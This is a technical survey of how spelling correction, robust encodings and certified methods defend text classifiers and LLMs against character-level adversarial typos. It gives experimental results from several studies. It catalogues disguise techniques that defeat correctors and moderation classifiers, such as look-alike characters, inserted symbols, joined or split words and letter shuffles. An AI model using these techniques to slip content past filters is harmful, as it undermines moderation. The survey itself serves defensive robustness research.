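The recogniser can output only 10,000 words. For anything else it predicts "unknown", and the builder has to decide what the classifier should receive instead. Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks:

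- Pass-through keeps the word as typed, including any misspelling.
- The neutral word replaces it with "a".
- The background model is a second recogniser, with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, which makes its own prediction.

The background model was trained on a separate collection of 54,000 film reviews. It handles only the words that the first recogniser can't identify, because it is less accurate on its own, as its larger vocabulary makes it harder to choose the right word.

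| Defence for BERT | Clean accuracy | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background model | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

With pass-through, the recogniser was barely better than After the Deadline against one edit. Most of its advantage came from the other two fallbacks.

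With the neutral word as the fallback, BERT's accuracy under swaps was 88.3 percent, the same as on unaltered reviews, because the recogniser ignores the order of inner letters. Swaps lowered accuracy to 85.5 percent with pass-through, because words that the recogniser failed to recognise reached BERT with their letters still swapped.

Added letters did the most damage, lowering accuracy with the neutral word to 78.0 percent. They had been the easiest edit to repair in the DeepWordBug test, but there the letter and its position were random, while this attacker could try every letter in every inner position and keep whichever worked. After the Deadline protected best against a single keyboard edit, with 80.0 percent accuracy compared with 78.8 percent for the neutral word.

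Small differences in the table may be due to chance. All the one-edit and two-edit scores with a corrector are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be in a sample of 200 reviews. If that was the sample size, the neutral word's lead over the background model was four reviews under one edit and one review under two edits.

In Pruthi and colleagues' results, one edit chosen by the attacker raised BERT's error rate to 25 percent even with the best fallback. Two edits per sentence is also a light attack, and later attacks on the same recogniser were stronger. Later papers sometimes describe the defence too generously. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), for example, cites Pruthi and colleagues for the claim that spelling and grammar checkers are robust against character-level attacks.

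### Why the most accurate recogniser was not the most robust

Pruthi and colleagues also measured how well each corrector repaired random misspellings. They altered every word the rules allow an attacker to change and counted how many words in the corrected reviews were still wrong. The recogniser's word error rate was lowest with the background model, at 6.9 percent, compared with 10.2 percent with pass-through and 10.6 percent with the neutral word. After the Deadline had an error rate of 11.2 percent. But the neutral word protected the classifiers better than the background model did in most of the attacks.

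To explain this, Pruthi and colleagues introduced a measure called sensitivity. They take a sentence, choose one word at random and make every permitted edit of a given kind to it. Each altered sentence then goes through the recogniser. Sensitivity is the average over sentences of

u / n

where n is the number of altered sentences and u is the number of distinct inputs that the classifier receives from them. A high value gives an attacker more inputs to choose from.

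Suppose an attacker tries 200 misspellings of "beautiful", and the recogniser restores 190 of them and predicts "unknown" for the other ten. If the neutral word "a" replaces those ten, the classifier receives two distinct inputs, "beautiful" and "a", so sensitivity is 1 percent. With pass-through, the ten misspellings stay as they are, so a subword model such as BERT receives 11 distinct inputs and sensitivity is 5.5 percent. A word-level model replaces all ten with its placeholder, so its sensitivity with pass-through is 1 percent.

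If a background model restores six of the ten difficult misspellings and turns the other four into four different wrong words, it leaves 4 errors, compared with 10 for the neutral word. But the classifier can then receive five distinct inputs, so sensitivity rises from 1 to 2.5 percent.

The measured values follow this pattern:

| Fallback | Word error rate | Sensitivity, word-level model | Word-level accuracy, one edit | Sensitivity, BERT | BERT accuracy, one edit |
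|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 11.3% | 63.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Background model | 6.9% | 13.1% | 59.6% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 63.2% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

For both classifiers, the fallback with the highest sensitivity gave the least protection. For the word-level classifier this was the background model, even though it made the fewest word errors. For BERT it was pass-through, which had by far the highest sensitivity. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that sensitivity generally mattered more than the word error rate, partly because all the error rates were fairly low. Three fallbacks are a small basis for a general rule, but sensitivity accounts for their different rankings on the two classifiers.

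Sensitivity values for different kinds of edit are not comparable. "Beautiful" has only six permitted swaps, so even a perfect recogniser, which always returns "beautiful", has a sensitivity of one in six, or 17 percent. With about 200 possible insertions, the lowest possible value is 0.5 percent. The neutral word's measured sensitivity was 17.5 percent for swaps and 0.8 percent for added letters, although swaps did no harm and added letters did the most harm. For a word like "beautiful", those percentages correspond to about one distinct input from swaps and between one and two from added letters. The number of distinct inputs is therefore a better guide than the percentage for comparing kinds of edit.

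Sensitivity, like Nguyen and Chen's robustness score, means little unless the corrector also gets most words right. But it takes little computation and needs no labels or attack on the classifier, so someone building a dictionary corrector can use it to compare thresholds and fallbacks. For a subword model, passing low-scoring words through unchanged will tend to raise sensitivity, as it did for the recogniser.

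### Using more of the context

Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020) tested whether using context better would give more protection. Their toolkit, *NeuSpell*, contains ten correctors. Two are conventional programs. Aspell ranks candidates by sound and weighted edit distance, and JamSpell combines a version of SymSpell's search with a language model based on three-word sequences. The other eight are neural networks that use the whole sentence.

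Jayanthi and colleagues first tested the correctors on about 63,000 sentences, mostly written by learners of English. In these sentences, 6.8 percent of the words were misspelled, so a corrector that changed nothing would have got 93.2 percent of the words right.

| Corrector | Misspellings repaired | Words right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 93.2% |
| Aspell | 48.7% | 68.0% |
| JamSpell | 68.9% | 97.2% |
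| BERT as a corrector | 79.1% | 93.4% |
| Recogniser with ELMo at the input | 79.8% | 96.5% |
| Recogniser with ELMo at the output | 78.5% | 98.0% |

The recogniser had the highest repair rate when combined with ELMo, a language model that represents each word based on the sentence it appears in. However, a corrector could repair many misspellings and still spoil many correct words. BERT repaired 79.1 percent of the misspellings, but the share of correct words was almost the same as with no correction, so it must have spoiled nearly as many words as it repaired. Aspell made the text much worse. JamSpell repaired fewer misspellings than any of the neural correctors but left more words correct than most of them.

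Jayanthi and colleagues then repeated the film-review experiment of Pruthi and colleagues using the recogniser with ELMo at the input, with the same kinds of misspelling in training. They compared this recogniser only with the original one using pass-through. The last column of the table below adds the earlier results for the neutral word. Each cell gives accuracy under one edit, then under two.

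| Classifier | Original, pass-through | With ELMo | Original, neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads words | 63.2% / 52.4% | 64.0% / 58.0% | 63.2% / 54.0% |
| Reads letters | 51.6% / 39.8% | 51.5% / 41.0% | 55.2% / 48.4% |
| Reads both | 61.5% / 56.5% | 64.0% / 54.5% | 61.5% / 55.5% |

ELMo helped the word-level classifier most, by 5.6 percentage points under two edits. It made little difference to the classifier that read letters, but changing the original recogniser's fallback to the neutral word improved that classifier by 8.6 points under two edits. This is consistent with the results for sensitivity, because the NeuSpell corrector also passes unknown words through. Combining ELMo with the neutral word might work better than either alone, but neither study tried it. The NeuSpell comparison also leaves out BERT as the downstream classifier, although BERT was the most accurate model on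 unaltered reviews and had the most to gain from correction.

Alshemali and Kalita (2019), in *Toward Mitigating Adversarial Texts*, combined edit distance with context in a corrector for nonword misspellings. They report average gains in accuracy of 26.56 and 16.27 percent on two sets of Yelp reviews. If these are percentage points, the larger gain would raise an accuracy of 50 percent to 76.56 percent, but if they are relative increases, it would raise it to only 63.28 percent. A reader cannot work out from an average gain alone how many reviews the classifier still gets wrong under attack, or how much accuracy the corrector loses on unaltered text.

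All of these correctors must choose one output for each word before the classifier reads it. *MockingBERT* (2022) describes an alternative by Liu and colleagues (2020), who trained a letter-based representation of words together with the classifier. An ambiguous misspelling such as "sweeat" can then keep some resemblance to both "sweet" and "sweat", and the classifier can use the rest of the sentence to interpret it. However, the builder must also train the classifier, which rules out a rented model.

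## Perturbations that correction cannot undo

Some typos have more than one possible origin. Jones and colleagues give the example of "aut", which results from adding a letter to "at" or dropping one from "aunt". A corrector that corrects each word on its own must give every "aut" the same correction. Better ranking can change whether it returns "at" or "aunt", but the correction will still be wrong wherever the other word was the original.

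Suppose an attacker may make up to d edits to a word. If two dictionary words are at most 2d edits apart, some string lies within d edits of both, and the attacker can use it in place of either. A corrector that considers each word in isolation can therefore restore every word only if all dictionary words are at least 2d + 1 edits apart, which is three edits even when the attacker may make only one. Real dictionaries fall far short of this spacing. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022) count 26 English words that are a single character away from "like".

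As with "baed", the neighbouring words are enough to identify the right correction in many of these cases, but not when both candidates fit. "A drull comedy" is one edit from both "a dull comedy" and "a droll comedy", which should get opposite labels. Strictly speaking, this edit is not a perturbation, because even a human reader couldn't tell which was meant, but a threat model that simply lists permitted edits still allows it. If the test data contain both phrases, no system can reach 100 percent robust accuracy.

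### How each step can fail

Many other perturbations leave the original word obvious but defeat one of the corrector's steps. The table sorts them by the step that fails, and a defender can use each row as a test category. Some examples come from Bhalerao and colleagues, who list ten types of disguise, some of them taken from public Facebook posts. The others come from *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020), a benchmark of character-level attacks.

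| Test category | Example | Step that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined words | "attacksare" | Splitting the text | The corrector looks up two words as one |
| Split words | "sha re" | Splitting the text | The corrector looks up fragments |
| Real-word errors | "lime" for "like" | Flagging suspects | The typo is in the dictionary |
| Many edits in one word | "dvrsrl" for "adversarial" | Finding candidates | The original is five edits away |
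| Look-alike characters | "sh/\re" for "share" | Finding candidates | Each disguised letter adds one or more edits |
| Phonetic spelling | "advorcariel" for "adversarial" | Finding candidates | The original is three edits away |

Joined words can lead to harmful repairs. "Noplot" is two deletions from "plot", so a corrector with a limit of two edits may turn "there is noplot" into "there is plot". The remedy is to count a missing or extra space as an edit, and to check whether an unknown string splits into two dictionary words before looking for single-word candidates. Joining fragments is riskier, because a corrector that joined any two neighbours would change "not able" to "notable". It should join them only if at least one is not a word, though this rule still misses words that an attacker has split into two valid ones.

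Some models may do better if joined words are left uncorrected. Eger and Benz attacked RoBERTa without a corrector and found that joining words was among the less harmful attacks, probably because a subword model can recover some of the missing boundaries itself.

In one of Bhalerao and colleagues' examples, "Please like and share" becomes "Plwase lime and sharr". A dictionary lookup can repair the first and last words, but it leaves "lime" because that is a valid word. Only a corrector that also checks valid words in context, as in the "thew" example, can restore "like". Dictionary lookup also misses corrupted numerals in the same way.

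When a word contains many edits, identifying the kind of change the attacker made is better than raising the distance limit. If the letters are all there in the wrong order, the corrector can ignore order and compare only which letters the words contain. This is far too loose on its own, because in a list of 466,551 English words, Bhalerao and colleagues found 312,790 that have exactly the same letters as at least one other word. Requiring the first and last letters to match removes many of these collisions, but then the corrector cannot undo a shuffle that moves either letter.

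Correcting phonetic spellings requires comparing how words sound, as Aspell does. Eger and Benz found these spellings the least harmful attack. Even with 80 percent of words selected for attack, RoBERTa lost at most about 10 percent of its score on clean text. But their program often produced a "phonetic" spelling identical to the original word, so the test changed fewer words than the 80 percent figure suggests. Inserted symbols and look-alike characters did the most damage. In a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa lost more than 40 percent of its clean score when only a fifth of the words contained look-alikes.

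### Normalising characters before lookup

The two most harmful attacks are also the easiest to undo with fixed rules, if the system applies the rules before dictionary lookup. Bhalerao and colleagues use two such rules.

The first rule removes alternating characters. The program joins runs of single letters, so that "s h a r e" becomes "share". It then deletes any symbol that separates all the letters of a word, as in "t-e-x-t". This also removes zero-width spaces, which are invisible on the screen but break a word apart for software. The rule has to run before the program splits the text at spaces, because splitting would turn "s h a r e" into five separate words.

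The second rule replaces look-alikes with plain letters. The program looks up single characters such as "î" in a public list from the Unicode website. Bhalerao and colleagues wrote their own list of 38 combinations for letters drawn with several characters, such as "/\" for "A" or "()" for "o".

They tested the rules on a classifier for "engagement bait", Facebook posts that ask for likes or comments. They disguised every test word of three or more letters with one of their ten methods, picked at random. The scores below give the probability that the classifier ranks a random engagement-bait post above a random other post, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. FastText represents a word through the short letter sequences it contains.

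| Classifier | Original posts | Disguised posts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT with normalisation | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| FastText with normalisation | 0.792 | 0.751 |

Normalisation recovered about three quarters of the performance FastText lost under attack and just over a third of what BERT lost, without visibly reducing performance on the original posts. This is a good result for two simple rules that address only five of the ten disguises. The other five include swapped letters and keyboard slips, which a dictionary corrector could handle after normalisation. Bhalerao and colleagues did not test that combination. They instead addressed the remaining disguises with a new set of word representations, whose score fell by only 0.031 under attack, but to 0.673, well below normalised FastText.

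The rules can corrupt code and text in other languages. Replacing "()" with "o" turns the command "print()" into "printo", and a list that strips accents turns the Spanish "año" ("year") into "ano" ("anus"). An attacker who knows the rules can also avoid them by mixing symbols or inserting only one, as in "lik,e". Because "lik,e" is one edit from "like", an ordinary corrector has a good chance of repairing it unless the splitting step has already cut it at the comma.

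### Combining edit distance with BERT

Eger and Benz suggested that a correction layer could probably deal with many of the errors their attacks caused. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) tested this in *BERT-Defense* by applying the attacks to 400 sentences and measuring how closely several correctors restored the originals. Both pyspellchecker and the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues did poorly, so Keller and colleagues built a corrector that sets no fixed distance limit and can change known words as well as unknown ones.

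BERT-Defense works in three stages:

1. It computes a Levenshtein distance, with swaps added, between parts of each observed string and the entries in BERT's vocabulary. It turns the distances into probabilities, so that each extra edit divides a candidate's weight by about 2.7. Because the program compares parts of strings, it can also consider several ways of splitting "isdriving".
2. It hides one word at a time and has BERT estimate which words fit the gap. It multiplies these estimates by the probabilities from the spelling. The neighbouring words may be corrupted too, so BERT receives a weighted average of their candidates instead of a single guess.
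3. GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, scores the finished sentences, which helps to choose between the different ways of splitting the text.

A second version weights certain edits differently. Each deletion of a symbol that occurs f times in a word adds 0.75^(f − 1) to the distance, so removing the five hyphens from "V-i-a-g-r-a" adds about 1.6 instead of 5. Each vowel inserted into a word that has none adds 0.3, which puts "drvng" 0.6 from "driving" instead of 2. Swapping a character for a look-alike adds less than other substitutions, and any rearrangement of a word's letters adds 1.

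The table gives the average character edit distance between the corrected sentence and the original. The single attacks used a perturbation level of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | pyspellchecker | Word recogniser | BERT-Defense | With special costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined words | 4.5 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Inserted symbols | 3.1 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Look-alike characters | 8.5 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
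| Vowels removed | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| Inner letters shuffled | 9.3 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| Phonetic spelling | 8.3 | 11.3 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Two random attacks in turn | 12.0 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 6.7 |

The general version helped most with joined words and look-alikes. For missing vowels and shuffled letters, nearly all of the improvement came from the special edit costs, which Keller and colleagues chose because they knew what the benchmark contained. The general version's results are therefore a fairer guide to how well correction would work against a disguise that nobody has anticipated.

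Edit distance ignores meaning, so it understates how well the general version works. On MoverScore, which measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, the general version scored 0.68 after one random attack, compared with 0.44 for pyspellchecker and 0.38 for the word recogniser. For most attacks, the share of sentences it restored perfectly was also 15 to 35 percentage points higher.

When BERT-Defense fails, however, it tends to produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning. One heavily disguised sentence began "China gives US regulators access". BERT-Defense returned "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over", while pyspellchecker left nonsense such as "rsxrdeo". A system can flag nonsense words for review, but it cannot catch a fluent wrong repair the same way.

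Keller and colleagues removed one component at a time and found that edit distance contributed most, because BERT often had too little context when many words were corrupted. Removing BERT also hurt performance considerably, but removing GPT made almost no difference.

They also asked 27 people to restore samples of the attacked sentences after seeing three examples. Overall, the version with special costs did about as well as these people. The people did better on phonetic spellings but had trouble with fully shuffled words, which suggests that a full shuffle often obscures the meaning. On untouched sentences, BERT-Defense introduced slightly more errors than pyspellchecker, but fewer than the word recogniser.

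BERT-Defense's slowness is a practical obstacle. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, it took 8 seconds per sentence, compared with 1.3 for pyspellchecker and 0.1 for the word recogniser. A moderation service with 10,000 one-sentence posts a day would keep that computer busy for about 22 hours. Keller and colleagues measured the restored text rather than a downstream model's answers, and their attacks did not search for the corrector's weaknesses.

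### Robust encodings

Jones and colleagues addressed the shared-typo problem without trying to recover the original word. Their robust encodings put "at" and "aunt" in one group. The classifier can no longer tell the two words apart, but an attacker can't gain anything by using a typo that could stand for either.

To build the encodings, Jones and colleagues took 100,000 common words and linked every pair that shares a typo. The simplest method puts all words connected by a chain of links into one cluster. A permitted typo of any word in the cluster then always maps to that cluster. But chains also bring together words that have no typo in common, such as "at" and "about", which each share a typo with the rare word "abet".

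A better method weighs two aims against each other. Stability is high when a word and its typos produce few different encodings:

stability = −Σ ρ(w) × n(w)

Here ρ(w) is the relative frequency of word w, and n(w) is the number of different encodings that an attacker can produce from it. Fidelity is high when different words keep different encodings:

fidelity = −Σ ρ(w) × ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

The vector v(w) represents the word w, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in its cluster. All words start out equally far apart. For a cluster of two words with frequencies a and b, the loss of fidelity is 2ab/(a + b). This loss is 72 for words that occur 90 and 60 times, but just under 2 for words that occur 90 times and once. Adding a rare word to a common word's cluster therefore loses much less fidelity than merging two common words.

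The method maximises a weighted sum of the two:

γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

The algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster, repeatedly makes the merge that raises the total most, and stops when no merge raises it. Setting γ = 0 produces the chained clusters, and γ = 1 keeps every word separate. Jones and colleagues used γ = 0.3, which gave the highest robust accuracy on a development set of film reviews.

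The program replaces each word in a cluster with the cluster's most common word, so BERT still receives ordinary words. It gives a typo the same encoding as the most common word the typo could have come from. "Aet", for example, could be a typo of "at" or "abet", and the program treats it as "at". If a string is neither a listed word nor a permitted typo of one, the program replaces it with BERT's mask token.

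### What the encodings gain and cost

Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one edit in every word of a text, as long as the word's first and last letters stayed the same. They tested six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, including film review classification and paraphrase detection. The typo corrector in the table is Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser, retrained for each task, with the neutral word as its fallback.

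| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | Not computable |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | Not computable |
| BERT with typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | Not computable |
| BERT with chained clusters | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The attack went through the text word by word, keeping the five most damaging versions found so far. It was modest, trying only deletions on long words and only a few random edits on short ones. The typo corrector's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 35.3 percent and probably much lower. The 71.3 percent for the balanced clusters is exact, so the gap between the two is at least 36 percentage points.

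On film reviews, the balanced clusters gave a robust accuracy of 80.7 percent when every word could be attacked, while Pruthi and colleagues' best result was 75.0 percent with a single edit per review.

The balanced clusters lose 10.1 points of clean accuracy compared with plain BERT, because the encodings discard distinctions between words. If attacks are as effective as in this test, the clusters give higher overall accuracy than plain BERT only when attackers alter more than about 13 percent of texts. The threshold is about 5 percent when the comparison is with the typo corrector, which itself loses 8 points on clean text.

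The average also obscures a failure on RTE, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Robust accuracy there was only 49.8 percent. A program that always gave the more common of the two possible answers would be right at least half the time, regardless of typos.

How much the encodings reduce clean accuracy depends on which edits they have to handle. For an attacker who can only rearrange a word's inner letters, Jones and colleagues clustered words by their first letter, last letter and unordered inner letters, the same three features that Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser uses. Such an attack cut plain BERT's accuracy from 86.2 to 15.7 percent. With these clusters, clean and robust accuracy were both 81.4 percent. Few words share all three features, so the encodings merge far fewer words.

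### Why encodings give a guarantee

Under Jones and colleagues' rules, the sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions, and the average film review has about 10⁹⁷. Nobody can run a classifier on all of them. The encodings convert nearly all of these versions into the same few inputs. With the balanced clusters, 66 percent of film reviews had only one possible input, so a single run of the classifier gives the answer for every permitted version. Across the six tasks, 46 percent of texts had only one. If three words in a text can each take two encodings, eight runs are enough.

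A corrector that picks the single best word offers no such shortcut if it uses context, because a typo in one word can change how it corrects another. The builder would have to try every combination of typos. A dictionary corrector that ranks candidates by frequency handles each word separately, so its builder could list the possible outputs for each word. Pruthi and colleagues' measure of sensitivity is based on the number of these outputs. But if each of 20 words can come out in three ways, there are about 3.5 billion possible inputs. The clusters are designed to keep this number small, which makes the check practical.

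The guarantee holds only for the edits the builder listed in advance. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, attacked both robust encodings and the word recogniser. Under the original rules, the encodings stopped almost every attack. When the attacker could also change first letters, or use characters other than lower-case English letters, most attacks succeeded against both defences. Normalising characters beforehand would stop some of these attacks, but adding first-letter edits to the rules would enlarge the clusters and further reduce clean accuracy.

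Later methods give guarantees against any edit anywhere in a text, without correcting the text first. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate the most that one edit can change the gap between the scores of the top two classes. If the gap is 2.5 and an edit can change it by at most 1, no two edits can change the answer. For small convolutional networks that sort news by topic, they guaranteed the right answer on 38.80 percent of texts against one edit and 13.93 percent against two. *CERT-ED* (2024) gives a similar guarantee that holds with a chosen probability instead of with certainty. These edit limits apply to the whole text, whereas Jones and colleagues allow an edit in every word, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

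## Correcting prompts for large language models

Large language models can often answer a misspelled question correctly, partly because their training text contains many typos. A corrector in front of such a model is worth adding only if typos still lower its accuracy and correction restores some of it. Zhu and colleagues tested both conditions.

The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks when 10 percent of the words contain an error. The benchmarks are BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) and GSM8K (school mathematics word problems). GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model from 2026, and the last two rows are for small open models.

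| Model | Clean text | Keyboard errors | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Letter swaps reduced accuracy most in mathematics. On GSM8K, they cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 84.5 to 56.9 percent and that of GPT-5.4 without reasoning from 97 to 82 percent. On BoolQ, GPT-5.4 lost only one percentage point. A BoolQ passage often contains several clues to the yes-or-no answer, while a mathematics problem usually gives each quantity once.

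GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typos with its reasoning mode on (14.7 points for keyboard typos, compared with 9.3 with it off). Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. The evidence for this is thin, because the GPT figures rest on 100 questions per benchmark and the gap between the two keyboard losses amounts to about 22 questions out of 400. In a separate test of GPT-4o, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on GSM8K problems with swapped letters from 40 to 70 percent.

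### Realistic typos and other languages

An error in every tenth word is a high rate even for careless writing. The learners' sentences that Jayanthi and colleagues used had errors in 6.8 percent of words. Zhu and colleagues also picked the words and letters at random, whereas typists make some errors far more often than others.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program called MulTypo that imitates typists more closely. It puts more typos in long words and towards the end of a word, and it swaps two letters only if different hands type them. On average, people judging English samples rated 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences as natural, compared with about 5 of 15 from a program that ignored the keyboard. Language models also performed better on text with MulTypo errors, perhaps because similar errors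 occur in their training text. The losses in the table may therefore overstate the harm from ordinary typing.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models in 12 languages and found that realistic typos still did harm. With typos in 10 percent of words, the Qwen models' average score on a reading test fell from just over 50 to about 45, but their score for judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed. In one comparison by size, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9 percent of its score and the largest lost 3.7 percent. Models were generally more robust in languages with plenty of training text. Translation from English was also less affected by typos than translation into English, which fits this pattern because the typos are in the source text.

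Some tests in other scripts use errors that a typist would rarely make. Zhu and colleagues adapted their keyboard errors to Chinese by replacing characters with others that have nearby numbers in Unicode, the standard list of characters, but these need not be close on a keyboard or in sound. The accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics fell from 94 to 64 percent. Mibayashi and Ohshima's Japanese tests included a common slip, typing Latin letters and digits in their wide form, which had little effect. A fixed normalisation rule can undo it without a dictionary.

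Dictated prompts raise a different problem because they can contain fillers such as "um", which are correctly spelled words that a spelling corrector would leave in place. Zhu and colleagues found that fillers were nearly harmless, but *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) found that adding them to clean prompts lowered accuracy for most of the models tested. No later repair corrected the answers that models got wrong because of casual speech.

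### How a misspelled word affects the rest of the prompt

Attention determines how much a language model draws on each of the other tokens when it processes a token. Zhu and colleagues found that fragments of misspelled words often received more attention than their share of the prompt. In one GSM8K problem, keyboard errors lengthened the prompt from 48 to 63 tokens, and the fragments received 67 percent of the attention. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answer, 14, to the clean problem but answered 4 to the misspelled version.

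Reducing attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy further, by up to 31 percentage points on GSM8K. The model apparently needs these fragments to recover the intended word.

Zhu and colleagues then ran four models on misspelled problems while substituting internal values from a run on the clean text. Substituting only the clean attention pattern lowered accuracy in all four models, significantly in three. Substituting only the vectors that represent the clean tokens raised accuracy significantly in one model. Substituting both recovered 45 to 71 percent of the lost accuracy in three models and had no significant effect in the fourth.

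A spelling corrector that works on text restores both the tokens and the attention if it repairs the whole prompt correctly. When it changes "porblem" back to "problem", the model receives the token or tokens it would have received from the clean text and computes its attention from them. The conclusion that spell-checking fails because it repairs only one of the two therefore doesn't follow for this kind of corrector.

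The oracle test by Zhu and colleagues supports this. An oracle is an idealised program with access to the right answer, in this case the clean text. Theirs replaced the tokens of each misspelled word with those of the original, and accuracy on GSM8K returned to its clean level in all four models. As they acknowledge, this result was inevitable because the oracle had reconstructed the clean prompt. The test still gives a useful ceiling for real correctors. If one recovers less accuracy, the shortfall must come from typos it missed or repaired wrongly, or from correct words it changed.

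Fragmentation alone also seems to do little harm in larger models. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, split every GSM8K problem into single-character tokens without changing the spelling. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 percent, although Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 82.8 to 69.6 percent. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, errors imitating those in scanned text fragmented words more than letter swaps did, yet the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 91 percent with them and 79 percent with swaps. Fragmentation can help a corrector find typos, but it does not reliably show which ones need repair.

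### A dictionary corrector for prompts

Zhu and colleagues built a corrector that sees only the misspelled prompt. It works as follows:

1. It checks each word for three signs of a typo. The word may be rare or missing from the dictionary, it may be improbable in its context according to a small language model, or it may break into unusually many tokens for its length.
2. It flags the word if a majority of the signs agree. A stricter version also requires the word to be missing from the dictionary.
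3. It replaces each flagged word with the most frequent dictionary word within two edits.
4. A conservative variant searches only one edit away and leaves the word alone if it finds no candidate with a recorded frequency.

Zhu and colleagues chose the thresholds on held-out examples and then tested the corrector on letter swaps. The corrector must count a swap as a single edit, because otherwise the conservative variant could not undo one.

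Choosing the most frequent word within two edits is risky for short words. "Tiem", which is "time" with its last two letters swapped, is two edits from "the", the most common word in English, so this rule would choose "the". The conservative variant rules out "the" but still chooses among "time", "them", "item" and "tie" by frequency alone.

The detector's F1 score was between 0.77 and 0.81, and fragmentation alone scored between 0.70 and 0.75. The corrector correctly restored 67.0 percent of the misspelled words with the two-edit limit and 69.9 percent with the one-edit limit.

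Zhu and colleagues also give a false-repair rate of 22 to 25 percent without defining its denominator. The figure fits the reported F1 score if it is the share of flagged words that were correct as typed. It can't be the share of all correct words, because with one word in ten misspelled, the detector would flag about 20 correct words for every 10 typos, and its F1 score could not exceed about 0.5 even if it found every typo.

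On that reading, a 100-word prompt with ten typos would lead to roughly these results:

| | Words |
|---|---|
| Typos restored | 7 |
| Typos changed to another wrong word | 1 |
| Typos missed | 2 |
| Correct words flagged, and at risk of a false correction | 2 to 3 |

The corrector would cut the number of wrong words from ten to five or six, but up to four of those would now be ordinary dictionary words, which Zhu and colleagues consider more harmful than the fragments they replace.

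In tests of four models on two benchmarks, BoolQ and GSM8K, the corrector did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the eight comparisons and significantly lowered it in one.

This is good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a small one, because each comparison used only 100 questions. In a related experiment with the same models, benchmarks and type of error, swaps lowered the models' BoolQ scores by only 4 to 10 points, so even a perfect corrector would have gained only 4 to 10 correct answers. The one significant loss may also be due to chance, given eight comparisons.

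The corrector was also simple. It ranked candidates by frequency and ignored the neighbouring words, which can distinguish "time" from "them" in most sentences. Ordinary correctors can do better than 70 percent on single edits. *LipSpell* (2026) includes a test of a Norvig-style corrector on 1,000 misspellings by learners of English. The corrector ranked the right word first for 87.3 percent of the misspellings at most one edit from the right word and 39.2 percent of the rest. However, the test used words already known to be wrong, so the corrector didn't have to detect the errors.

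### Gains and losses in other spell-checking tests

Zhu and colleagues also tried an ordinary spell-checker and two prompting methods with Llama-3.1-8B. They report the results as percentages of the accuracy lost to typos. For the spell-checker, these were gains of 30 and 13 percent with keyboard errors, on BoolQ and GSM8K respectively, and losses of 10 and 29 percent with swaps. Converted into answers out of 100 questions, the effects look much smaller:

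| Change in right answers | BoolQ, keyboard | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, keyboard | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the typos | −10 | −10 | −16 | −14 |
| Spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Warning about typos in the prompt | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Rewriting by the model itself | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |

The spell-checker's gains and losses cancel out. Differences of one to four answers could easily be due to chance, so this test doesn't show that spell-checking helps with keyboard errors or harms text with swaps.

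In another of their tests, a program replaced suspicious tokens in misspelled prompts with the nearest dictionary form, which lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ from 83 to 65 percent for prompts with swaps and from 64 to 53 percent for prompts with keyboard errors. The program had changed correct words in the passages.

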